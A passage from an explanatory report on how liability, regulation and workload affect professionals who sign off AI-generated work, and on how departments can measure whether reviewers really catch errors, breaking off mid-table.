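| Nothing (the case involved no AI) | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed each time, but about 50% more people sided with the patient when the AI had found it than when the AI had also missed it. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". He suggests that people assume AI is always right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes errors.

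His explanation fits the third row less well. Support for the patient fell from a half to a third when people learned that the AI's all-clears are sometimes wrong, though this ought to make agreeing with one look less excusable. Perhaps people reasoned that if the AI rarely misses a bleed, this one must have been very hard to see.

These results give a radiologist worried about being sued more reason to follow the AI's alarms than its all-clears. If the AI marks a spot she considers harmless, ordering another test protects her, and the patient bears the cost and worry if it was unnecessary. If she sees a faint shadow that the AI has not marked, reporting it is still safer, because half the participants blamed a radiologist who missed the bleed when the AI missed it too. Fear of lawsuits would therefore lead to more false alarms, but it gives her no new reason to drop her own suspicions. Grayson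 Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes a similar point about the downside of disagreeing with the AI in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

That article describes the team's follow-up study, which tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist. The researchers gave 282 people the same brain bleed case, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

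Mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly when she formed her own judgement before seeing the automated suggestion, although she reached the same wrong answer. The study cannot show whether they valued her independence or the extra reading, because the radiologist who judged independently also read the scan twice. A hospital that adopts this routine also has to find time for the second reading, and a radiologist with 100 scans may do both readings badly.

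All these participants read a short summary alone and had nothing at stake in their answers. Real jurors hear witnesses, take instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which side people sympathize with than of the chance of losing a lawsuit.

### Medical software that leaves no time to check

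US regulators treat the time available for checking as part of the software's safety. Under a 2016 law, software that gives doctors recommendations is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued about three weeks earlier.

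Its fourth condition is that the software must be intended to let a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on that recommendation. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. It also warns that automation bias, which it links to errors of both commission and omission, increases in urgent situations.

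The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same program predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, it counts as a medical device. Software that analyses scans is a device regardless of how much time the doctor has.

The 2022 version dealt with urgent decisions mainly under the third condition. Time is now one factor under the fourth condition. A summary from the legal publisher Mondaq says this change gives developers more flexibility. The added flexibility looks slight, since the current text still rules out software intended for critical, time-sensitive tasks. The January revision did relax other points. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that software can now qualify with only one recommendation, whereas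 the 2022 version required several.

Cooley also objects that the FDA supports its point about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is thin support for a rule that decides which products need regulatory review, and later experiments on people under time pressure have produced conflicting results. However, the rule doesn't depend on time pressure making the bias stronger, because someone who has no time to review a recommendation can't review it, whether or not she trusts the machine.

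A larger gap is that the guidance accounts for urgent decisions but not for heavy workloads. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the basis of the recommendation. A program that suggests treatments for kidney failure fits this description because the decision is not urgent. But a doctor with forty such decisions to make today may have as little time for each as if it were urgent. The FDA judges a product by its intended use, and the supplier does not control how many decisions the doctor has to make in a day.

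The guidance is not binding and does not decide who pays for an injury, but it may matter in a lawsuit. If a supplier avoided regulation by presenting its product as one that doctors can check, it can cite that in its defense when a doctor fails to check it.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a document in a US federal court certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that she has a serious argument for changing the law. She does so to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The official notes to the 1983 version of the rule list the time available among those circumstances. A tight deadline might therefore excuse a lawyer who had three hours and overlooked an obscure later decision, but it is a poor excuse for failing to check a cited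 case that she could have looked up in 20 seconds.

An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the document. A judge can also impose them without a request from the other side, but Judge Failla held in the Flycatcher case that this requires a finding of bad faith. As the National Law Review explains, it was enough that the lawyer knew his way of using AI would very probably produce false citations and went ahead anyway, even if he did not know that the citations were false. On this reasoning, a lawyer who knows that a program invents cases and files its output unread may be acting in bad faith, even if she hopes the cases are real. Her law firm is normally held jointly responsible.

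Professional conduct rules apply even if nobody asks for sanctions. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association applied its model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, to generative AI. The duty of competence requires a lawyer to understand what a tool can and cannot do, and to check its output. How much she must check depends on the tool and the task. If she has tested a program on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate, she need not reread every contract in the set. This reasoning supports selective checking of summaries, but a court will still expect her to have read the decisions she cites.

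Under the opinion, managers and supervisors must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow them. An official comment to the model rules also tells lawyers to control their workload so that they can handle each matter competently. A partner who gives an associate thirty citations to check in four minutes may therefore be breaking the rules herself. The opinion lets a lawyer who bills by the hour charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft, which gives her a financial incentive to check it that a lawyer on a fixed fee lacks.

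The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a pupil (trainee) barrister cited five non-existent cases while arguing that a London council should house a homeless man. She denied using AI for her research, but later accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

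The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they answer for the work of a trainee. If a lawyer puts false citations before a court, a referral to the regulator will usually be appropriate, and public criticism alone will rarely be enough. For contempt of court, the lawyer must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true; carelessness is not enough. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the court decided against contempt proceedings in both cases before it.

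The barrister described an extremely busy practice and said that nobody had checked her written work, which her chambers disputed. The law centre that instructed her, a charity with few staff and a very large caseload, did not usually check the citations that barristers supplied. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and had held that the whole legal team, including solicitors, was responsible for checking. The law centre's usual practice therefore did not excuse it. The High Court cleared the centre's paralegal, who had repeatedly asked for copies of the cases and had passed everything to her supervisor.

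The High Court also warned heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that everyone complies. In future hearings of this kind, courts can be expected to ask whether they did. This lets English judges examine leaders' conduct as well as that of the person who signed, although the warning does not require leaders to give lawyers enough time to check.

A sanction protects the court, so a client who lost money because of a bad brief has to sue separately for malpractice. He must prove the same elements as the radiologist's patient, and causation is often the hardest. He usually has to show that he would have done better with a competent lawyer, which means arguing the original case again in the malpractice suit.

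A lawyer can therefore be fined by the court without being liable to her client, or the reverse. If she cites ten invented cases in support of a hopeless claim, the court may fine her, but her client has lost nothing because the claim would have failed anyway. If she relies on a real case that does not support her point and overlooks one that does, the error may go unnoticed and unpunished, yet her client may have lost a good claim. As invented cases become easier to detect, errors involving real cases may account for more of the harm to clients.

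### The engineer's seal and the unlicensed programmer

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer puts her seal on a design to show that she was in "responsible charge" of it. The model law that state licensing boards draw on defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. Many boards discipline engineers for "plan stamping", which means sealing finished drawings without having supervised the work. An engineer who receives a complete design from software, skims it and seals it would be doing something very similar. She has a stronger claim to responsible charge if she chose the loads, set the limits, followed the main decisions and made her own calculations.

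The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City shows the harm that can follow when engineers seal work they haven't checked. The walkways fell on a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The original plan hung both from the roof on the same rods. During construction, the steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without anyone there calculating whether the connections could bear the load.

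The engineers argued that, by custom, the fabricator was responsible for designing such connections, but Missouri's licensing board revoked their licences, and a state appeals court upheld the discipline in 1988. No software was to blame, but an engineer who seals an AI's design, assuming the supplier has checked it, would be relying on much the same argument.

Most programmers don't need an engineering license. The body that prepares US engineering licensing exams began offering one for software engineers in 2013 but stopped after 2019 because only 81 people had taken it. US courts have mostly refused to treat programmers as professionals whom customers can sue for malpractice. A software engineer who approves a faulty change without checking it therefore risks her reputation and job, but seldom her own money. If the change exposes medical records or shuts down a payment system, the people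 harmed bring claims against the company that employs her or sold the program, under its contracts, privacy law or ordinary negligence law.

This puts more of the cost on the employer that sets the output target. It also leaves her with no licensing rule to cite when her manager asks her to approve changes faster, whereas a structural engineer can reply that her state board would discipline her.

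### Employers, suppliers and insurers

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the hospital usually pays for the radiologist's mistake. A patient can also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as assigning a list of scans that nobody could read safely. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their negligence.

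In the English health service, NHS Resolution uses a common fund to cover negligence claims involving AI, even where staff used a tool without approval. It does not cover the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence. It tells clinicians to check AI results before making a clinical decision, as they would the results of any other test. It thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS body that treated them than the software developer.

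Liability does little to restrain output targets, because most mistakes never lead to a payment. In the earlier invented example, raising the target from 100 items a day to 200 lets through 3.7 more errors. Suppose one missed error in 50 does $250,000 worth of harm, and one in ten of the people harmed wins compensation. The extra errors then do $18,500 worth of harm a day but cost the employer only $1,850. If the employer earns $40 from each of the 100 extra items, or $4,000 a day, it still profits from doubling the target. The one-in-ten rate may be too high, since a large study of New York hospital patients treated in 1984 estimated that under 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim.

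A hospital that has compensated a patient can try to recover the money from the software supplier, depending on their contract. NHS Resolution advises health bodies to agree a clear route for recovery with suppliers and to require them to carry enough indemnity cover. Without such terms, the supplier may have limited its liability to the price of the software and told users to verify everything.

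EU law is about to make suppliers easier to sue. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless. Courts can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A doctor's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the supplier owes the patient, although the supplier may be able to claim a share from the doctor's hospital afterwards.

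The directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It would help a patient whose tumour the software missed, but not a company that lost a lawsuit because its lawyer's program invented a case. The patient may also struggle to prove that the software was defective. If the supplier stated that the tool misses 10% of cancers, it may not be defective merely because it missed this patient's.

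In the UK, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, wants AI to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to BreezyScroll. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the society thinks doctors should not automatically be liable when a tool that someone else developed or installed contributes to harm. The government has agreed to review the proposals.

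The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than compensating people harmed by them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per day. A regulator could perhaps interpret "support" to include enough time, but a hospital could also warn its radiologists about automation bias in training and still assign them more scans than they can check carefully.

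Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The listed uses include AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not an ordinary drafting tool in a law firm or a general coding assistant.

Insurers have started to limit their exposure to claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. Many professional policies have no such exclusion, but under a broad one, a firm could lose its cover because an associate used AI to tidy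 up a brief, even if she checked every citation. Firms should check their policies for these exclusions before they raise targets because of new software.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complicated automated system fails, blame settles on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person protects the technology.

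One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although designers had given them a misleading instrument. She found a similar pattern in the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

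The radiologist is in a similar position. Her employer chose the target and the supplier decided to show her the draft before she had looked at the scan, but neither is named on the report. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, reports that British doctors worry that poorly introduced tools will add to their workload and leave them responsible for errors in AI-generated text. HSJ (2026), a health service magazine, found that the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, received only eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025, two of which led to an investigation, and six in the first half of 2026.

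The usual reply is that a signature should show that the signer checked the work. Patients cannot inspect the hospital's staffing or the supplier's test results, so they rely on a named person having looked. If being busy excused the signer, a signature would give patients the least assurance when the department was under the most pressure. Professionals can also refuse to sign, an option the operators at Three Mile Island did not have. The public gives professionals the exclusive right to approve certain work partly in return for using that power to refuse.

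The first fatal accident involving a self-driving test car shows how both arguments can be right. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to guard against inattention. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. They charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

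The argument that whoever signs is liable is strongest when a check was quick and the signer skipped it. A lawyer who files an invented case could have looked it up, even under time pressure. The argument is much weaker when there was not enough time for all the day's checks. The radiologist can then be blamed for signing scans she had not properly read, but not for failing to read 100 of them. Refusing to sign also puts her at a disadvantage, because a colleague who signs everything will meet the target and she will not.

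Courts can hold several defendants liable for the same injury and divide the cost according to their responsibility. In practice, employers and insurers pay most of the compensation, so individual professionals face discipline and damage to their reputation more than financial loss. For example, a hospital can settle a claim over a missed tumour without changing its workload targets, while the radiologist may have to explain the error to her regulator.

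## How to tell whether suggestions are really checked

Heads of radiology departments, law partners and engineering leads need to know whether their staff really check automated suggestions, ideally before a missed error ends up in court. The most useful figure would be the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers catch. Most departments can't calculate it because they don't know how many wrong suggestions their reviewers received. Their software records how often reviewers accept suggestions, how long they take and what they click. Managers can use these records to identify some reviews that cannot have been real, but not to count the errors that got through.

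### What the ordinary records show

A high acceptance rate can mean that the tool is good or that nobody checks its suggestions. If a tool gets 1% of its suggestions wrong and the reviewer catches every error, she accepts 99%. If the tool gets 4% wrong and she catches only a fifth of the errors, she accepts 99.2%. Changes in the rate are more informative. If acceptance jumps in the month that reviewers' targets go up, and the software hasn't changed, a manager has reason to look closer.

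The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as accepting a suggestion. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started 58% of their 919 replies from the AI's draft, but only 43% of those replies, or about 25% of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), thinks organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The law may treat these reviewers' decisions as fully automated, and it restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this to a hiring manager who rubber-stamps the rejection of low-scoring candidates.

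Time per item is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real checks. A lawyer who approves an eighteen-page brief forty seconds after opening it has not read it. A long time is much weaker evidence, since the file may have been open over lunch. Averages hide how time is spread across items, which matters most. The invented reviewer with 200 items a day spends six minutes on each of 56 items and one minute on each of the other 144, and so has the same average as a colleague who spends 2.4 minutes on every item. A manager should look at the spread and compare reviewers of similar skill on similar items, because an expert can properly check an easy scan quickly.

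A log of the references a reviewer opened can also show that she did not check a suggestion. If the only proof of an error is in a source she never opened, she is unlikely to have caught it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this unusually clearly, although its reviewers were AI systems. They checked drafts against companies' financial statements, one line per lookup. They caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. People are less dependable once the page is open, as the "looking but not seeing" errors showed. A lawyer who knows that the firm counts clicks can also open every case without reading any of them.

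Comments show that somebody read at least the part they refer to. An approval without comments doesn't show whether anybody read the change, and most approvals in the code projects described earlier had no comments. Voss points out that a program's history shows the same "approved and merged" whether a colleague understood the change, clicked the button to unblock a teammate, or never saw it because an automatic rule merged it. Voss suggests permanently labelling automatic merges as automatic, which at least keeps them out of the count.

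Counting edits can mislead in the same way. Biro and colleagues gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to a summary by the medical publisher epocrates, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty ones completely unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so some doctors must have changed the wording and left the mistake in. Counting every edited draft as checked would have greatly overestimated the catch rate.

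Late corrections are the only one of these signals that involves actual errors. They include addenda to scan reports, letters correcting briefs and fixes to approved code. Voss notes that in the projects Gön and colleagues studied, developers pushed more changes after approvals without a comment. Some of those changes may be ordinary further work, but they do mean the approved version was not the final one. As with reverted code changes, a low number of late corrections may only mean that nobody has found the errors yet, and the number will rise when a department starts looking harder, even as its work improves.

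### Finding the missing number

To find out how many wrong suggestions reviewers received, someone can re-examine a random sample of signed work, or plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

For the first, the invented reviewer handles 4,000 suggestions in a month, at 200 a day, and 160 of them are wrong. She corrects 64 and signs the other 96, but her manager can count only the corrections. A second reviewer then checks 500 of the signed items, chosen at random, and finds 12 errors. At that rate, the full 4,000 would contain 96 missed errors, so the catch rate is 64 out of 160, or 40%.

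This method uses real errors, so its results reflect real work better than results from planted errors. It is slow, because 500 full checks at six minutes each take 50 hours. The second reviewer should form her own judgement before seeing the suggestion or the first reviewer's verdict, or she may defer to them too. She will still miss some errors, and if she misses a tenth of them, the estimate will be about 43%.

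Small audits can find problems but seldom give reliable rates. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Even if each doctor had reviewed a different error, catching five out of six would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The audit also found six omissions. To judge whether each one mattered, the researchers checked notes that the doctors had written by hand, which left out the same item 58% of the time. Without that comparison, an auditor may blame the software or the reviewer for leaving out something that most doctors would not have written down.

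Seeded errors are much cheaper, because the manager already knows where they are. Twenty of them take the reviewer about two hours to check.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a department expects its reviewers to catch 90% of errors and investigates anyone who catches 14 or fewer out of 20. The table shows how often a reviewer would be investigated, if each error is equally hard to catch and the reviewer's results are independent.

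| True catch rate | Chance of catching 14 or fewer of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 98% |

A reviewer whose true catch rate is 90% would score 14 or below out of 20 only about once in 90 tests, so such a score is a warning worth acting on. But 42% of reviewers whose true rate is 70% would pass, so a pass is weak reassurance. Testing more reviewers also raises the chance of a false accusation. If 30 reviewers all catch 90%, there is a 29% chance that at least one scores 14 or below, so the manager should repeat the test before drawing any conclusion about that person.

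Even a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 9.5% of errors, at 95% confidence. If she misses a share *m* of errors, her chance of catching all 30 is (1 − *m*)^30, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 9.5%. To bring the upper limit below 5%, she would have to catch about 60 out of 60. Where a single miss can kill someone, few departments will plant enough errors to show that the catch rate is as high as they would like.

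### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have far more experience testing whether people really check than hospitals, law firms or engineers do. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fake.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones, using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough sorting. By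 the last half-year, it took 189 tests to reach 0.7, because most screeners were catching nearly all the fakes and their scores were close together. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 tests.

A manager with 20 seeded errors can therefore spot a collapse in checking, but she cannot fairly rank her staff.

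Screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items that testers carried through the checkpoint, a smaller share than they found of the fake threats. Those who scored better on the fakes also found more of the real items, but a score of 90% on the fakes does not mean that a screener finds 90% of real weapons. The study supports the method of measurement, but it did not measure how often people overrule software, because the screeners had no automated suggestions to defer to.

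One reason for the gap may be that many of the fake images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged about a third to be unrealistic in some way, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

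### Rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared one time in ten and 30% when they appeared one time in a hundred. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that training does not remove the effect. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a smartphone game and found that players detected extremely rare items very poorly.

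The best evidence from working professionals comes from radiology. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, which raised cancers from about 0.3% of the workload to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the women had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the department had missed.

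The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, since people in a laboratory know they are being tested. But the pattern matches the other search experiments. Evans and colleagues think that when cancer is rare, readers need stronger evidence before calling a doubtful shadow suspicious, and they stop searching sooner. Neither habit is foolish, because most doubtful shadows are harmless.

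As software improves, its remaining errors may therefore become harder to catch. Nobody has shown that the effect is as strong for lawyers reading citations as for people searching images, but it would be unwise to assume that lawyers are unaffected.

The rarity of errors also makes testing harder. Suppose a tool gets one suggestion in 200 wrong, and a manager plants an error in every twentieth item for a week. Errors are now about eleven times as common as usual, so the catch rate she measures applies only to that week. If she plants one per hundred items instead, conditions are closer to normal, but a reviewer who handles 100 items a day will take 20 working days to see 20 planted errors.

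A second opinion doesn't fully solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, except in one condition where only 10% of items were targets. Each person in that condition missed more than half of the targets, so the majority tended to miss them too.

### Which errors to plant

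The score depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. A department that plants only obvious errors will get a score that is too high. The safest source of test errors is the department's own record of real errors that its reviewers missed.

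Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that none caught were all deletions of information. People are also weak at noticing missing information, so a test set made up only of invented citations and wrong doses would leave out the errors reviewers are most likely to miss.

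The set also needs items without errors, like the 50 healthy mammograms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Judging reviewers therefore requires both the share of errors they catch and the share of correct items they reject. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Code review has no data comparable to the airport data. Tufano and colleagues planted faults in small programs for an experiment, but they did not test a working team on its own code over several months.

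### Keeping the test safe and honest

A seeded error must never reach a patient, a court or a building. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases invented names and record numbers, and blocked the reports from becoming official. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, the system identified the case as a test. A software team can plant a fault in a copy of the program that nobody can merge. Law firms and design offices are safer using copies of finished work, because someone could forget to remove a false citation from a live brief before filing it. However, somebody may recognise an old case.

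Testing screeners with fake threats can cause disruption if the software fails to identify the threats as tests. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray screen. She responded correctly, but it was a test image, and the software did not display the message identifying it as one. Schneier (2006) recounts in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* that staff searched the bags by hand, found nothing and evacuated the airport. The checkpoints stayed shut for two hours and the disruption affected at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*.

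Staff may also learn when a test is coming. Later the same month, government inspectors were partway through secret tests at 14 US airports when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) emailed some 388 of its employees a warning that described the testers' methods and one tester's appearance. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it by then. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) concluded that such warnings distort results and make it impossible to compare airports. The TSA denied that its email had compromised the tests. Reviewers can know that tests happen, as airport screeners do and the radiologists who gave Evans written consent did, but they should not know which week a test will come or which item it will be.

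The score can become a target in itself, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for theirs. Buser and colleagues found that scores at one airport rose over four years, but they could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the pictures. They suggest replacing the easiest images as average scores approach 90%. If a law firm tied bonuses to catching planted citations, its lawyers would probably become very good at spotting invented cases but no better at noticing when a real case doesn't support the point.

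The ICO's guidance *Human review* lists a version of this test, which it calls mystery shopping, as an option. The ICO also expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. A judge may one day read such a log, because parties to a lawsuit in the United States or England generally have to hand over relevant documents. Legal privilege covers some documents, and US law protects certain hospital quality records. A file showing that a radiologist caught 14 of 20 planted errors in March, and that her target went up in April, would help a patient prove that the hospital knew about the problem. A department should take legal advice before the first test, and record what it did about every poor result. Skipping the test would give the department little protection, because its system already holds the time stamps on 100 signed reports.

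## Which changes keep checks working under a full workload

A department whose reviewers catch only 14 of 20 planted errors will probably try the cheapest remedies first: a training course and an on-screen warning. These don't reduce the workload, and researchers have mostly tested them on people who had plenty of time. Later, the department may change what reviewers see, when they see it, or how many items they have to sign.

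### Training and warnings

Training can teach reviewers how a tool can fail, but it doesn't give them time to check the tool's output. In Qazi's 2025 trial, flawed advice still lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 percentage points, and Sullivan & Cromwell filed its faulty motion despite having training modules. The training may still have prevented worse results in both cases.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions or estimated numbers from pictures, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, had its uncertain parts highlighted, or left the answer implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept advice when it is right. In some conditions, people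 became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice.

A general warning applies equally to good and bad suggestions. Suppose it leads the invented reviewer, who checks 200 suggestions a day, to reject an extra 5% of both kinds. Eight of the 200 are wrong and 192 are right, so each day she stops 0.4 more errors and rejects nearly ten more sound suggestions. Each sound suggestion she rejects takes her time, and she will probably soon start ignoring the warning.

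### Cues that single out a suggestion

A cue attached to a particular suggestion can work better, provided it appears more often on wrong suggestions than on right ones. Qazi and colleagues tested this in their second trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on each. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

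One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for the advice on that case. According to the trial's registration, three language models each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average determined the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

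Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence of a benefit, but its size is uncertain. Doctors could also score higher without catching more of the planted errors, because they earned points for plausible alternative diagnoses, evidence on each side and sensible next steps. The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

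The second trial does not establish that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial. Every doctor in the second trial received some wrong advice, so nobody knows how well the same doctors would have done with sound advice throughout.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light seem more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. A language model may easily detect a mistake that a researcher inserted, yet repeat one that comes from its own training. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, which is closely related to the system giving the advice. In ordinary use, both could make the same mistake, and the light could turn green when the advice is wrong.

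Reading the light takes a second or two, but the checking it prompts takes longer. The trial's registered plan allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, or twelve and a half minutes each. The trial therefore doesn't show whether a doctor with two minutes per case would do that checking when the light is red.

In an experiment with a tighter time limit, however, confidence labels on automated advice brought no overall gain. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's choice between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The aid was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw a label describing it as "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. They also accepted more of the wrong advice labelled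 "highly".

The same paper describes an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a confidence display made pilots less prone to automation bias. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could reject all of it without checking and usually be correct. The low-confidence advice given to the students was right 60% of the time, so they had to check it to benefit from the label.

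### Judgement first, and what it costs

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several versions, which they called cognitive forcing. Some participants had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the AI's advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, add that forcing can make people accept good advice less often.

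Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US doctors. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis. The AI gave its diagnoses first in one group, while doctors in the other group answered first and then revised. The system could then show both sets of diagnoses together, with the points of disagreement and a critique of each.

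| Who answered first | Average score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
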